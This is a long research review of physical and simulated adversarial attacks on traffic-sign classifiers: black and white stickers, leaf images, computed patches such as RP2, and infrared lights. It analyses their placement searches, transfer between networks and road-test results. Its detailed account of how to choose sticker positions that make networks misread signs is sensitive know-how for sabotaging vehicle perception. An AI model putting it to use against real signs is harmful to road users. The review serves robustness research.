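The average over the two signs that the classifier misread is 64.14%. Counting the failure as zero is defensible, since a universal sticker should work on every sign, but the resulting average combines how many signs the sticker fooled with how confident the classifier was. An average of 30% could come from one of the three signs being misread with 90% confidence, or from all three being misread with 30% confidence.

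Each average covers three signs, so one misread sign can contribute at most 33.3 points and two at most 66.7. An average above 66.7% therefore means that the sticker fooled the classifier on all three signs. Eleven of the 100 black sizes exceed 66.7%, the smallest measuring 25 by 50, but no white size does. Only six white sizes exceed 33.3%, and about two thirds of the white averages lie between 30% and 33%, whether the sticker is small or large. The most likely explanation is that most white stickers fooled the classifier on only one sign, with a confidence of around 95%. That sign was probably Merge, which the classifier misread with high confidence in every row of the table.

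With one side fixed at 50, the black sticker's average rose from 31% to 80% as the other side grew from 10 to 40, then levelled off. The averages for white stickers mostly reflect a single vulnerable sign, which even a 10 by 20 strip could disguise. The table shows only a dash for a black strip of that size, presumably because it fooled the classifier on no sign. The two strips cover the same area, and the program searched for the best position for each, so colour must have mattered as well as area.

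Larger stickers can also be placed in fewer positions. A thin strip fits in many places within the shared area, but a rectangle half as wide as the sign has to sit near the middle, where the symbol or lettering usually is. The size results therefore show the best result available to each size and do not separate the effect of size from that of position.

Adding a second sticker did not help. Two black stickers reached a lower average than one, partly because two large ones do not both fit in the shared area. The averages for "black, then white" and "white, then black" differ by 14 points, although the order should not matter if a program tries every pair of positions, since both orders cover the same arrangements. Perhaps the program fixed one sticker before placing the other, in which case it may have missed better pairs.

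Three photographs are too few to support the word "universal". The program chose each position using the same three signs on which Etim and Szefer then reported success. To show that a position works on any sign, they would have had to keep some signs out of the search and test the finished sticker on those. They also expect the idea to work equally well on other models, but tested only LISA-CNN. Their study closely fits a complaint by Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), who write in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* that research on these attacks has mostly repeated similar experiments with black and white patches on the same few models, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN.

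### Leaves and simulated obstructions

In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) used pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves instead of stickers, reasoning that an investigator would assume a leaf had landed there by accident. The attack again targeted LISA-CNN, using five photographs of signs. For each pair of sign and leaf, a program searched a grid of positions, a range of sizes and eight rotations 45 degrees apart, and kept the combination that gave the most confident wrong answer.

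The search found a placement that caused a misclassification for 10 of the 15 pairs of leaf and sign. All three leaves worked on the merge, right turn and pedestrian crossing signs, only the maple leaf worked on the stop sign, and none worked on the yield sign. Confidence in the wrong class ranged from 38% for a poplar leaf on the right turn sign to 97% for a maple leaf on the merge sign.

The leaves ranged from a tenth to half of the sign's area, measured as a square patch around each leaf. On a stop sign 75 centimetres wide, the smallest patch would be about 22 centimetres across, which a large maple leaf could fill. The largest would be about 48 centimetres across, too big to pass for a leaf that had blown onto the sign. Etim does not report which size worked best for each pair, so it is unclear how many of the ten successes needed an implausibly big leaf. The effect of colour is also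 unclear, because each species was tested in only one colour and shape.

The leaf results help explain why the classifier in the rectangle study mostly mistook stickered signs for a pedestrian crossing. Leaves produced the same error on the merge sign every time, and on the stop sign in the one case where a leaf worked. A maple leaf and a black rectangle have little in common, so the cause probably lies more in the classifier than in what covers the sign. The classifier may default to certain classes whenever part of a sign is hidden, perhaps because those classes were common in its training images, though neither paper checks this. In both studies, the yield sign was the hardest to disguise and the merge sign the easiest, which also suggests that results from these few signs reflect the biases of one network.

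Etim also looked for a measurable difference between leaves that worked and leaves that did not. The study ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, on each image with and without its leaf. It then compared the edges' total length, average direction and average brightness, and the centre point of all edge pixels.

| Average change after adding a leaf | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
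|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 36.6% | 34.2% |
| Edge brightness | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| Shift of the edges' centre point, in pixels | 4.8 | 7.0 |

Edge brightness looks the most promising of the measures that Etim suggests could help to detect attacks, but the results for individual images are less encouraging. An oak leaf fooled the classifier on the right turn sign while changing edge brightness by only 0.1%, and a maple leaf failed on the yield sign despite changing it by 7.2%. Much of the difference between the averages comes from the signs themselves. All three attacks on the merge sign succeeded, but its photograph was dark, so the same change in brightness was a larger percentage. The stop sign allows a fairer comparison because attacks on it both succeeded and failed. The successful maple leaf changed edge brightness by 6.6%, compared with 3.6% for the oak leaf and 0.8% for the poplar leaf.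 This supports Etim's suggestion, but only for one sign. A car would also lack the clean photograph needed to measure any change.

In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of disturbances and networks, editing shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions into images from GTSRB and a second collection called PTSD, and testing both specialised sign classifiers and general-purpose networks. They describe the attacks' success rates as high. The most robust networks contained a spatial transformer, which learns to shift, turn and rescale an image before the rest of the network classifies it. Its advantage was clearest against shadows and light. Straightening an image cannot bring back a digit that something has covered, which may explain why the advantage was less clear against obstructions, but it is less obvious why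 straightening should help with a shadow.

### How much does rotation matter on its own?

None of these studies isolates the effect of sticker rotation. Berghoff and colleagues varied it together with position and size and published one score for all three. Etim tried eight angles but reported only the best combination for each sign and leaf, so a reader cannot tell whether the other seven angles worked as well.

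The rectangles provide a little indirect evidence about orientation, because swapping a rectangle's height and width amounts to a quarter turn, at least on a sign about as wide as it is tall. The black 40 by 50 sticker averaged 80.24%, and the 50 by 40 one averaged 72.11%. The largest gap was between 25 by 50, at 72.31%, and 50 by 25, at 57.20%. Among the black stickers with a longer side of 45 or 50 that fooled the classifier at all, the same orientation had the higher average every time, by between 0.4 and 15 points. Orientation therefore seems to matter for long black rectangles on these three photographs. However, the program searched for a new position after each swap, so the comparison is between each orientation's best position. Turning a sticker without moving it could have a larger effect.

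White rectangles show no such consistency. The 25 by 35 sticker beat the 35 by 25 one by about 11 points, but the 40 by 25 sticker beat the 25 by 40 one by about 9. Most of these differences probably come from the classifier misreading one more or one fewer sign.

A simple program could test the effect of angle properly. It would keep the image, the sticker and its centre fixed, turn the sticker a few degrees at a time and record the scores at each step, then repeat this for many images and positions. Testing both a round printed sticker and a plain rectangle would separate the effect of the pattern from that of the area covered. Until somebody publishes such a test, any claim that a particular angle is dangerous for ordinary stickers is a guess.

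### What edited images leave out

In an edited image, the sticker is added after the sign is photographed. The photograph may be dim, hazy or slightly blurred, while the sticker has sharp edges and a uniform colour. On a sign photographed in shade, a pure white sticker can be brighter than any white paint around it. A classifier might react to that mismatch, which a real sticker in the same shade would not produce. Etim and Szefer argue that Street View photographs imitate physical attacks well because the signs are real. These photographs show that the classifier can read signs from outside its training collection, but they don't make the sticker more realistic.

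Hingun (2023) tried to reduce the mismatch with *REAP*, a benchmark of more than 14,000 signs from street photographs. A program adjusts each added patch to the angle and lighting of its sign. An attack's success in simpler simulations did not predict how well it worked on REAP, and patch attacks looked less threatening than earlier work had suggested. REAP is still a digital test, and it concerns computed patches, which may depend on fine detail that poor light destroys. A plain black rectangle has no fine detail, so poor light might affect its results less.

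The appearance of the stickers is another gap. Real stickers carry club crests, band names and slogans, and they tear, fade and overlap. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues point out in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* that researchers had focused on attacks and neglected the stickers that ordinary people put on signs as vandalism. Plain rectangles are poor substitutes for such stickers, and the generic stickers in the BSI and LatticeFlow test may be too.

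Edited images also give the classifier one cropped still of a sign, whereas a car's camera records the sign in many frames as the distance and viewing angle change. An inexpensive experiment could at least test whether edited stickers affect the classifier in the same way as real stickers in photographs. Researchers could put a real sticker on a spare sign on private ground, photograph the sign with and without it, and then edit the same sticker into the clean photograph in the same placement. If the classifier gave similar scores to the real and edited versions across many signs and lighting conditions, researchers could place much more trust in the thousands of digital tests.

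## Ordinary stickers in random and chosen places

Bayzidi and colleagues, at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich, did much of this experiment in 2022. They edited pictures of ordinary stickers into sign images, adjusting each sticker to match the photograph, and then drove towards real signs with stickers on them. They also compared random places with places a program chose, so their results are relevant to accidental misreadings as well as attacks.

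They attacked 11 well-known image networks, all trained on GTSRB with 299-pixel input. These included four ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and InceptionV3, the design that both of Berghoff and colleagues' classifiers are based on. The attacks covered five signs: 30 km/h, yield, stop, no entry and children crossing. Misreading any of these signs could be dangerous, and their distinguishing features are in different places.

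### Matching a sticker to its photograph

For brightness, the program averages all the pixel values in the photograph to get $b_x$ and multiplies the sticker $o$ by a factor between 0 and 2. For contrast, it multiplies the sticker by the ratio of the two standard deviations, which measure how widely the pixel values spread:

$$o_x = \frac{b_x}{\lambda}\,o \qquad\text{and}\qquad o_x = \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(o)}\,o$$

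The constant $\lambda$ keeps the brightness factor in its range. A dark photograph gives a factor below 1, which darkens the sticker.

To match the sticker's blur to the photograph's, the program applies a filter to the photograph that responds to sudden changes in brightness, and takes the standard deviation $s$ of the result. A sharp photograph has strong edges and therefore a high $s$. The program then smears the sticker sideways with a filter $13 - s$ pixels wide, so a blurry photograph gets a blurrier sticker. The smear is horizontal to imitate the motion of a car.

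The brightness and contrast formulas don't fit together well. Multiplying a sticker by some factor also multiplies its standard deviation by that factor. If the program measures $\sigma(o)$ after adjusting the brightness, the contrast step exactly cancels the brightness step. If it measures $\sigma(o)$ beforehand, the two factors multiply. The paper says only that the program applies the steps in sequence, which is consistent with both readings. It prints edited stickers beside photographs of the real ones for comparison by eye, but it does not compare a network's scores for the two.

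### Three ways to choose a place

The random method draws stickers from a pool and puts them anywhere on the sign. The program repeats this 100 times for each experiment, checks that every part of the sign's face has been covered at least once, and averages the results.

The saliency method needs access to the network's internals. It computes how much a slight change in each pixel of the clean image would change the score of the predicted class. It centres a sticker on the pixel with the largest value, then deletes the values under the sticker and in a margin around it so that the next sticker goes to a different spot.

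The Monte Carlo method needs only the network's outputs. It takes each sticker in the pool, tries it in 100 random positions, and keeps the position that does most damage. It then compares the stickers, fixes the most harmful one in place, and starts again with the next. The measure of damage is the average loss

$$L(o+s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i + o + s),\,y_i\big)$$

where $o$ stands for the stickers already on the sign, $s$ for the new one, and the plus signs for laying them on the image. The loss $\ell$ grows as the network's confidence in the true class falls. With a pool of 20 stickers, say, choosing five would mean testing 10,000 arrangements, each on $n$ images. The method never moves a sticker once it has fixed it, so it can miss a better combination. It varies the sticker and its position, but the description includes no change of angle.

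Averaging over $n$ images makes this search more realistic than treating each photograph separately, because an attacker with a real sticker needs one arrangement that works from many distances and in different light. Etim and Szefer averaged similarly, but over three different signs.

### Random stickers did little harm

Up to five stickers in random places, covering up to about 20% of the sign, caused no significant drop in accuracy, even on the 30 km/h and children crossing signs, whose distinguishing details all lie near the middle. The Monte Carlo method lowered accuracy more than the other two methods for every sign and every network. On the children crossing sign, two or three stickers over the central symbol brought accuracy close to zero.

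The chosen stickers that were effective in the later road test covered about 18% of the sign on average, slightly less than the 20% that random stickers could cover without much effect. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of how likely a classifier is to misread a stickered sign.

Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that the stickers people put on signs for their own reasons would not usually fool these networks, unless someone deliberately places them over critical features. This is reassuring about accidental effects, but a program spreads random stickers over the whole sign, while people choose spots that they can reach and that others will see. A football fan could therefore cover a critical feature, such as the "3", without meaning to affect recognition. The tests also left out fluorescent stickers and other unusual materials, which could look very different to a camera. Even a drop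 in recognition too small to call significant could add up across a large fleet.

### The drive towards real signs

For the road test, the group fixed a phone to a car's dashboard and filmed in 4K while driving towards each sign from 50 metres away. They filmed each sign without stickers and then with the stickers that the Monte Carlo method had chosen. Testing every network on every sign was not feasible, so they picked two networks by hand for four of the signs and three for the children crossing sign.

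| Sign | Frames read correctly, clean | Frames read correctly, with chosen stickers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.85% | 0.71% |
| Yield | 100% | 2.59% |
| No entry | 99.64% | 5.15% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 0.70% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary stickers harmed recognition more than Eykholt and colleagues' computed stickers (RP2) on every sign except Stop, where neither had any effect. Brown and colleagues' printed patch covered more of the sign than either but had little effect. Bayzidi and colleagues therefore argue that covering a sign's important features matters more than adding a conspicuous pattern.

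The road test shows that stickers without a computed pattern, put in places chosen on a computer, can cause recognition errors on a real sign filmed from a moving car. However, frames from one drive resemble each other, so a result of 0.71% comes from a few approaches rather than thousands of independent trials. The hand-picked networks may also have been more or less vulnerable than the rest. The group did not film signs with random stickers, so their reassuring conclusion about those stickers rests on edited images alone.

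### Why Stop survived and 30 km/h did not

Only the digit 3 distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from several other speed limit signs. A stop sign has a longer word and the only octagonal outline in GTSRB, and the searches on different networks did not converge on any one part of it. Bayzidi and colleagues reached this explanation by inspecting the images.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, blanked out a square of 9 by 9 pixels in GTSRB images of 32 by 32 pixels and moved it across a grid of 36 positions. A normally trained network misread about 3% of the images when the square was at the border and between 50% and 59% when it was in one of the four central positions. The square was always the same size and had no pattern, so position explains the difference. Part of the difference is trivial, though,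 because a square in the corner of the image may cover more of the street behind the sign than of the sign itself.

Bayzidi and colleagues suggest that designers could accept the answer "30 km/h" only when a "3" is visible in the image. Their paper includes no test of whether people could read the stickered signs, so some of the successful attacks on the 30 km/h and children crossing signs may have left a driver unsure too.

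The networks classified the yield sign correctly in fewer than 3% of the frames. In Germany this sign is an empty white triangle with a red border, and it is the only triangular sign that points downwards. The result is harder to explain because the sign has no symbol to hide, and more worrying because a driver would recognise it with several stickers on it. Perhaps the stickers worked by adding what looked like a symbol to the blank white area. The networks evidently made little use of the sign's shape.

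Stop signs are harder to disguise than speed limit signs, but the perfect result for Stop does not hold for every network. On edited images, ResNet18 averaged only 8.55% accuracy over the five signs when the search had chosen ordinary stickers for that network. Even if it misread every image of the other four signs, it can have read at most 43% of the stop signs correctly, since 5 × 8.55 = 42.75.

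### Stickers chosen on one network and tested on another

To measure transfer, Bayzidi and colleagues tested each of their 11 networks on images edited with the stickers chosen for every network. Their published averages include each network's result on its own stickers, which makes transfer look slightly better than it was. The last column below leaves that result out.

| Network used to choose the stickers | Its own accuracy | Average accuracy of the other ten |
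|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 8.6% | 32.4% |
| ResNet50 | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNeXt50 | 19.7% | 50.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 21.0% | 56.5% |
| VGG19 | 38.6% | 43.6% |

Across all 11 networks, accuracy averaged 22% on the network used for the search and 40% on the others. The stickers were therefore less effective on the other networks but still caused them to misread most of the images. Stickers placed by the saliency method transferred less well, with accuracy averaging about 54% even in the best case for the attack.

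Transfer is plausible here because the networks all rely on the same parts of a sign. A sticker that covers a digit hides it from every network, whereas a computed pattern can depend on a quirk of one network. Results still varied by network. Stickers chosen on InceptionV3 transferred worst, although InceptionV3 was easy to fool with stickers chosen on other networks. The two VGG networks were the hardest to fool, and within most families the deeper networks were harder to fool than the shallower ones.

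All 11 networks were trained on the same German images, so they may share weaknesses caused by gaps in that data, such as a lack of stickered signs. A car maker's network trained on other images might not have these weaknesses. The transfer results are therefore strong evidence about different network designs trained on the same images, but weaker evidence about an unknown car.

### Typical placements and worst placements

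These results can be consistent with the robustness scores of 33.8% and 27.2% that Berghoff and colleagues measured with a single sticker, because the random test measures the effect of a typical placement and the robustness score measures the effect of the worst one. Five stickers placed at random did little harm, but one sticker in the worst place was enough to fool a classifier on most images.

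Let $A(\theta)$ be a classifier's accuracy when every image has its sticker in placement $\theta$, counting only images that the classifier reads correctly without a sticker. For the same classifier, images and set of placements $\Theta$,

$$\frac{1}{|\Theta|}\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}A(\theta)\;\ge\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}A(\theta)\;\ge\;R$$

The left side is the average accuracy over random placements. The middle is the accuracy under the single placement that lowers it most, which the Monte Carlo search tries to find. The right side is the robustness score, for which the worst placement can differ from image to image. This score can never exceed the middle value, because an image classified correctly under every placement is also classified correctly under that single one.

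The gaps can be large. Suppose a program tries ten sticker placements on each of ten photographs of one sign, and the classifier gets 10 of the 100 resulting images wrong.

| Where the ten errors fall | Random placement | Worst single placement | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each placement fails on a different photograph | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| One placement fails on all ten photographs | 90% | 0% | 0% |

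Both rows have the same random average and robustness score, but they describe very different risks. In the first row, someone who puts up a real sticker fools the car in one photograph out of ten, wherever they place it, while in the second they can fool it every time. The middle column is therefore the most useful for judging an attack with a real sticker, and Bayzidi and colleagues' search shows that its values can be very low.

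*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) measured both typical and worst placements on everyday photographs by moving one computed patch, covering about 5% of the picture, across a dense grid of positions. Among the images that a ResNet-50 otherwise classified correctly, the patch fooled the network on 39% when placed at random, and on 84% in at least one position. Accuracy was therefore 61% under random placement and 16% under the worst placement, which is the equivalent of the robustness score. Signs may behave differently, and an ordinary sticker would probably do less harm in a random position than this patch did, which would widen the gap between random and worst placement. For computed patches on GTSRB images, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) also found random positions generally less effective than positions chosen by saliency.

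The choice of measure probably does not explain the whole difference between the two sticker studies. Bayzidi and colleagues attacked five classes and adjusted their stickers to each photograph, whereas Berghoff and colleagues' scores cover the whole data set and stickers of varying size and orientation. Neither paper reports the other's measure for its own networks. Calculating all three measures from one set of test results would take little extra work and would show how much of the difference remains.

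### Searching over position and angle

Wei and colleagues gave the attacker control over rotation as well as position. They developed their method on face recognition and then applied it to signs. The attack is black-box, but it needs the model's scores as well as its answers. For a photograph $x$, a sticker $s$ and the true class $\hat{t}$, the search looks for the placement

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} f\big(g(x; s, \theta),\, \hat{t}\,\big)$$

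where $g$ puts the sticker on the image at the position and angle in $\theta$, and $f$ is the score that the model gives to the true class.

Trying everything would take too many queries, so the method relies on a regularity in where stickers work. On 1,000 faces from each of two collections, the researchers tried a sticker in every permitted position. Where an attack was possible at all, the successful positions formed clusters on more than 96% of the faces. A position that nearly works is therefore a good place to look for one that does. The search uses this in an evolutionary algorithm, with these settings in the face experiments:

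1. It starts with 120 random combinations of position and angle and asks the model to score each.
2. It creates new candidates in two ways. Some come from taking the best combination so far and adding half the difference between two others, which explores distant parts of the face. Others come from testing eight neighbouring positions around a good combination.
3. It compares each new candidate with an old one and keeps the better of the two.
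4. It stops when the model gives a wrong answer, or after 30 rounds.

At the start of the search, the algorithm's only goal is to lower the score of the true class. Once the top two classes have almost equal scores, the goal is also to raise the runner-up's score, since a small increase is then enough to make it the top class.

The face experiments compare this shortcut with an exhaustive search on one network. Trying all positions and 30 angles fooled the network on 79.5% of the faces and took an average of 11,640 queries. The evolutionary search fooled it on 76.3% with an average of 478 queries.

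For signs, Wei and colleagues trained a YOLO detector on Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (TT100K), a collection of Chinese street scenes. An attack counted as successful if the detector gave the sign the wrong class or no longer found it. On 1,000 test images, one sticker on a sign lowered the detector's mean average precision from 0.82 to 0.23. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs a detector finds with how often its detections are right, averaged over the classes. The attack's success rate was 83.5% in the results table and 85% in the text, with an average of 435 queries.

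The search ran separately on each image, so this result, like Berghoff and colleagues' scores, describes worst placements. Without a test of random placements on the same signs, it is unclear how much of the damage came from the search. The effect of the angle is also unclear, because the algorithm chose position and angle together.

Most of the stickers in these attacks were small and did not cover the symbol on the sign, which does not fit well with the idea that ordinary stickers work mainly by hiding important features. The task may explain this, since a detector has to find the sign before classifying it, and a sticker near the rim could disturb the outline. The stickers' content may also matter. In the face experiments, colourful stickers and those with facial features tended to be more effective, which suggests that an ordinary picture can add misleading evidence even though nobody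 designed it to.

Wei and colleagues also put stickers on two real signs and photographed them from about one and three metres, at viewing angles of up to 20 degrees. The detector read a 100 km/h limit as 40 or 30, and a "motor vehicles only" sign as a pedestrian crossing. These examples show that a placement calculated on a computer can work on a real sign. The researchers argue that small errors in placing the sticker matter little because the successful positions cluster, but they demonstrated this clustering on faces, not on signs. An attacker would also need a model whose scores they can see, and a car does not normally show those to its driver.

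### Place and pattern on real signs

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) offers a further check on the importance of position. The researchers mounted a spinning strip of infrared lights in front of a stop sign. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records a bright disc. The researchers used a simulation to identify the region where the disc would cause the most errors, and they deliberately placed the display outside it. The table gives the share of video frames that two networks misread while the display showed a full disc.

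| Network and position of the display | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, inside the sensitive region | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, outside it | 1.45% | 5.26% | 85.80% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small, inside the sensitive region | 40.69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small, outside it | 0% | 0% | 1.19% | 62.97% |

With the lights off, both networks read the sign correctly in every frame from the poor position, so the mounting did not cause the errors. Up to 10 metres, moving the same display to the poor position made an attack that usually worked fail almost every time. At 20 metres the attack often worked from the poor position too, possibly because the glare spread over more of the sign, which now filled fewer pixels. A sticker gives off no light, so a poorly placed one may not become more effective at longer range.

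*A collection of easily deployable adversarial traffic sign stickers* (Lengyel, Remeli and Szalay, 2021) provides some evidence that the pattern matters too. The researchers developed 27 patches and compared them with a random patch. They call the patches stickers, but the examples count as computed patches because they were designed to cause particular misreadings, such as 30 km/h read as 120 km/h or a priority road sign read as Stop. Printed and fixed to real signs, both of these patches worked as intended, as did one that made an "ahead only" sign read as "no vehicles". The random patch had no effect on the 30 km/h sign or the "ahead only" sign.

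The random patch serves the same purpose here as the random stickers in Bayzidi and colleagues' study, and it was just as harmless. But the comparison suggests that a special pattern can succeed where an arbitrary one fails, provided the two patches covered similar parts of the sign. This limits how far one can generalise from the road test in which ordinary stickers beat computed ones. A sticker needs no special pattern if it hides the only digit that matters, but otherwise it has to mislead the classifier in some other way.

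Lengyel and colleagues consider their patches a realistic threat because making and applying them takes no special knowledge or precision. Hamon and Junklewitz reached nearly the opposite conclusion after trying to reproduce a different attack. The photographs from Budapest show that a printed patch can work on a real sign, but individual successes don't show how often a carelessly applied patch would work.

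## Stickers with a computed pattern

An attacker who computes a sticker's colours can control the visual evidence it adds as well as its position, and can aim for a particular misclassification. On traffic signs, this work began with Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), the method Eykholt and colleagues used to design their stop-sign stickers.

### What RP2 computes

RP2 is a white-box method. It looks for a change $\delta$ to the sign's colours that makes this sum as small as possible:

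$$\lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

As before, the mask $M$ marks where the sticker goes on the sign, so the method cannot alter the street behind the sign. Inside the mask, RP2 adds $\delta$ to the sign's colours instead of replacing them. A large positive change gives white, and a large negative one gives black.

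The size penalty $\lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p$ keeps the change small. A high weight $\lambda$ produces a faint pattern and a low one a bold pattern.

The non-printability score, NPS, keeps the colours within a printer's range:

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p}\prod_{p'}|\hat p-p'|$$

The penalty for each colour $\hat p$ in the pattern is the product of its distances to all the printable colours $p'$. It is zero if $\hat p$ matches a printable colour exactly, because one of the distances is then zero, and large if $\hat p$ is far from all of them.

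Minimizing the last part of the sum pushes the pattern to fool the classifier. The loss $J$ falls as the classifier $f$ becomes more confident in the attacker's class $y^*$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over many images $x_i$ of the sign. A pattern that works in only one image therefore has a high average loss. The images include photographs taken from various distances and angles and in different light, and edited versions with other crops and brightness levels. The alignment function $T_i$ keeps the pattern in place on the sign in each image.

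Unlike expectation over transformation, a method that averages over simulated changes only, RP2 also uses photographs. Eykholt's group thought simulation would miss some of what happens to a printed object. The number of photographs can be modest. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), used 34 for its posters.

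### Finding the regions and filling them

The researchers ran RP2 in two stages. In the first, the mask covered the whole sign, and they penalized the size of the changes using the L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. In the second, they limited the mask to a few regions and used the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Changing one pixel by 1 has a norm of 1 under both L1 and L2. Spreading the same total over ten pixels, 0.1 each, still has a norm of 1 under L1 but only 0.32 under L2. Because spreading the change doesn't reduce its L1 norm, under L1 the change collects in the pixels that influence the classifier most.

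On the stop sign, the first stage concentrated the changes in several small regions. The researchers drew rectangles over these regions, partly because rectangles would pass for abstract art, and the second stage filled them in. For LISA-CNN, the result was plain black and white rectangles, so one of the best-known computed stickers has almost no pattern inside it. RP2 supplied the regions and the choice of black or white for each.

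In another test, the stickers spelled "LOVE HATE" to imitate graffiti. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in 10 of 15 photographs, compared with 15 of 15 for the rectangular stickers. Evtimov and colleagues think the letters were less effective because they confined the change to parts of the sign that influence the classifier less.

### The stop sign tests

The attacker's chosen class was a 45 mph speed limit for LISA-CNN and an 80 km/h speed limit for GTSRB-CNN. The table counts only images that the network assigned to that class.

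| Classifier | What covered the stop sign | Stationary photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster of the sign with a faint pattern | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 |
| LISA-CNN | "LOVE HATE" lettering | 10 of 15 | no test |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white rectangles | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 |
| GTSRB-CNN | Rectangles computed for this network | 12 of 15 | 28 of 32 |

The researchers took the stationary photographs from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. They tried angles above 30 degrees only at 5 feet, and from 25 feet onwards they photographed the sign only from straight ahead. The 15 photographs are therefore weak evidence about a sign viewed from a car that is far away and to one side.

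For the drive-by tests, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and filmed as it approached from about 250 feet away and passed the sign, at up to 20 mph. They used a mostly empty car park, and a team member held the sign. Each figure comes from classifying every tenth frame of two recordings. The classifier read the clean sign correctly throughout. The attack failed mainly in frames taken less than about 5 feet from the sign, where it would be too late for a car to react. A system that took a majority vote over the frames would still have reported a speed limit. But all 33 frames come from two approaches, and other researchers soon disputed whether such signs would fool a moving car's detector.

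Some of the results were also close, which the counts don't show. With the rectangles, LISA-CNN's confidence in the 45 mph limit averaged 62%, but at 5 feet and 45 degrees it was 37%, compared with 31% for "Stop". GTSRB-CNN was far more confident but less consistent. It gave the 80 km/h limit at least 95% confidence from straight ahead at 10 feet or more. At an angle of 15 degrees, it correctly answered "Stop" from 10 and 15 feet, but not from 5 or 20.

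The researchers also changed the stickers' size and material by hand after seeing how they looked in resized photographs. The success rates therefore reflect both the algorithm and several rounds of adjustment by people who could check the classifier's answers. An attacker without access to the model could not make those checks.

### Why a patch that works anywhere is weaker

RP2 computes a sticker for one sign and one spot on it, and only the view changes. Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that would work on any picture, in any position, and at a range of sizes and rotations. Their method looks for the patch

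$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $A$ scales and rotates the patch according to $t$ and puts it into image $x$ at location $l$, and $\hat y$ is the attacker's class. The average now covers different scenes and placements as well as different views.

This freedom has a price. Let $g(p,l)$ be the success of patch $p$ at location $l$. Then

$$\max_p\,\mathbb{E}_l\big[g(p,l)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_l\Big[\max_p\,g(p,l)\Big]$$

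On the left side, the attacker must use the same patch at every location, while on the right side, the attacker makes a new patch for each. The left side can never be larger than the right, and the gap grows when different locations need different patterns. In this invented example, the attacker can choose from three patterns.

| | Success at location 1 | Success at location 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
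| Pattern A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Pattern B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Pattern C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An attacker who knows the location can reach 90%. If the location is unknown, pattern C is the best choice and reaches 60%. A larger patch can make up for some of the loss because it gives the method more pixels to change.

Karmon and colleagues report that Brown's patch covered about 10% of the image for a success rate of about 90%, and about 35% of the image when it was disguised as something harmless. Their own square patch covered 2% of the image and, when limited to displayable colours, made the target the network's top answer in 74% of tests.

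Success also depended on which wrong label the square was meant to produce. On pictures of bananas, Karmon's square aimed at "baseball" succeeded 98% of the time and the one aimed at "volcano" 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small square can imitate a baseball's local texture more easily than a volcano's overall shape. If so, an attacker may find it much easier to make a sign pass for some signs than for others.

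A patch loses more strength if it also has to work on an unfamiliar network. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used three networks to compute ten patches, allowing for shifts and rotations. Each patch covered about 5% of an everyday photograph. Those three networks gave the attacker's chosen answer for 26% to 61% of the images. Three other ordinary networks did so for only 2% to 11%, but their accuracy still fell by 20 to 28 percentage points.

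Someone attacking a road sign does not need all this freedom, because they know the sign in advance and will place the sticker within a few centimetres of the planned spot. Brown's patch performed weakly in Volkswagen's road test, which fits this reasoning.

### How much depends on the classifier

Besides LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, attack studies often target CNN-STN, which contains spatial transformers. Ten of the 19 studies listed in the 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues attacked one of these three designs or a closely related one.

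In their 2024 comparison, Pavlitska and colleagues trained all three designs and five general-purpose image networks on both LISA and GTSRB. Their attack had two stages, like RP2's, but used only simulated changes of view. One version produced inconspicuous grey marks, and the other could use visible colours.

Pavlitska and colleagues first edited the marks into images. With the inconspicuous version on an American stop sign, the three standard network designs misread it as a 45 mph sign with 80% to 95% confidence. ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet made the same mistake with only 31% to 47% confidence, while MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both versions. The researchers conclude that the standard designs are significantly easier to fool, and that new attacks need testing on a wider range of networks.

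Size alone does not explain this. LISA-CNN is the smallest of the eight, with about 0.7 million adjustable weights, but GTSRB-CNN is the largest, with 16.5 million. Low accuracy does not explain it either. The retrained LISA-CNN design classified 99.7% of the clean LISA test images correctly, up from 91% in the RP2 study, and was still the easiest to fool.

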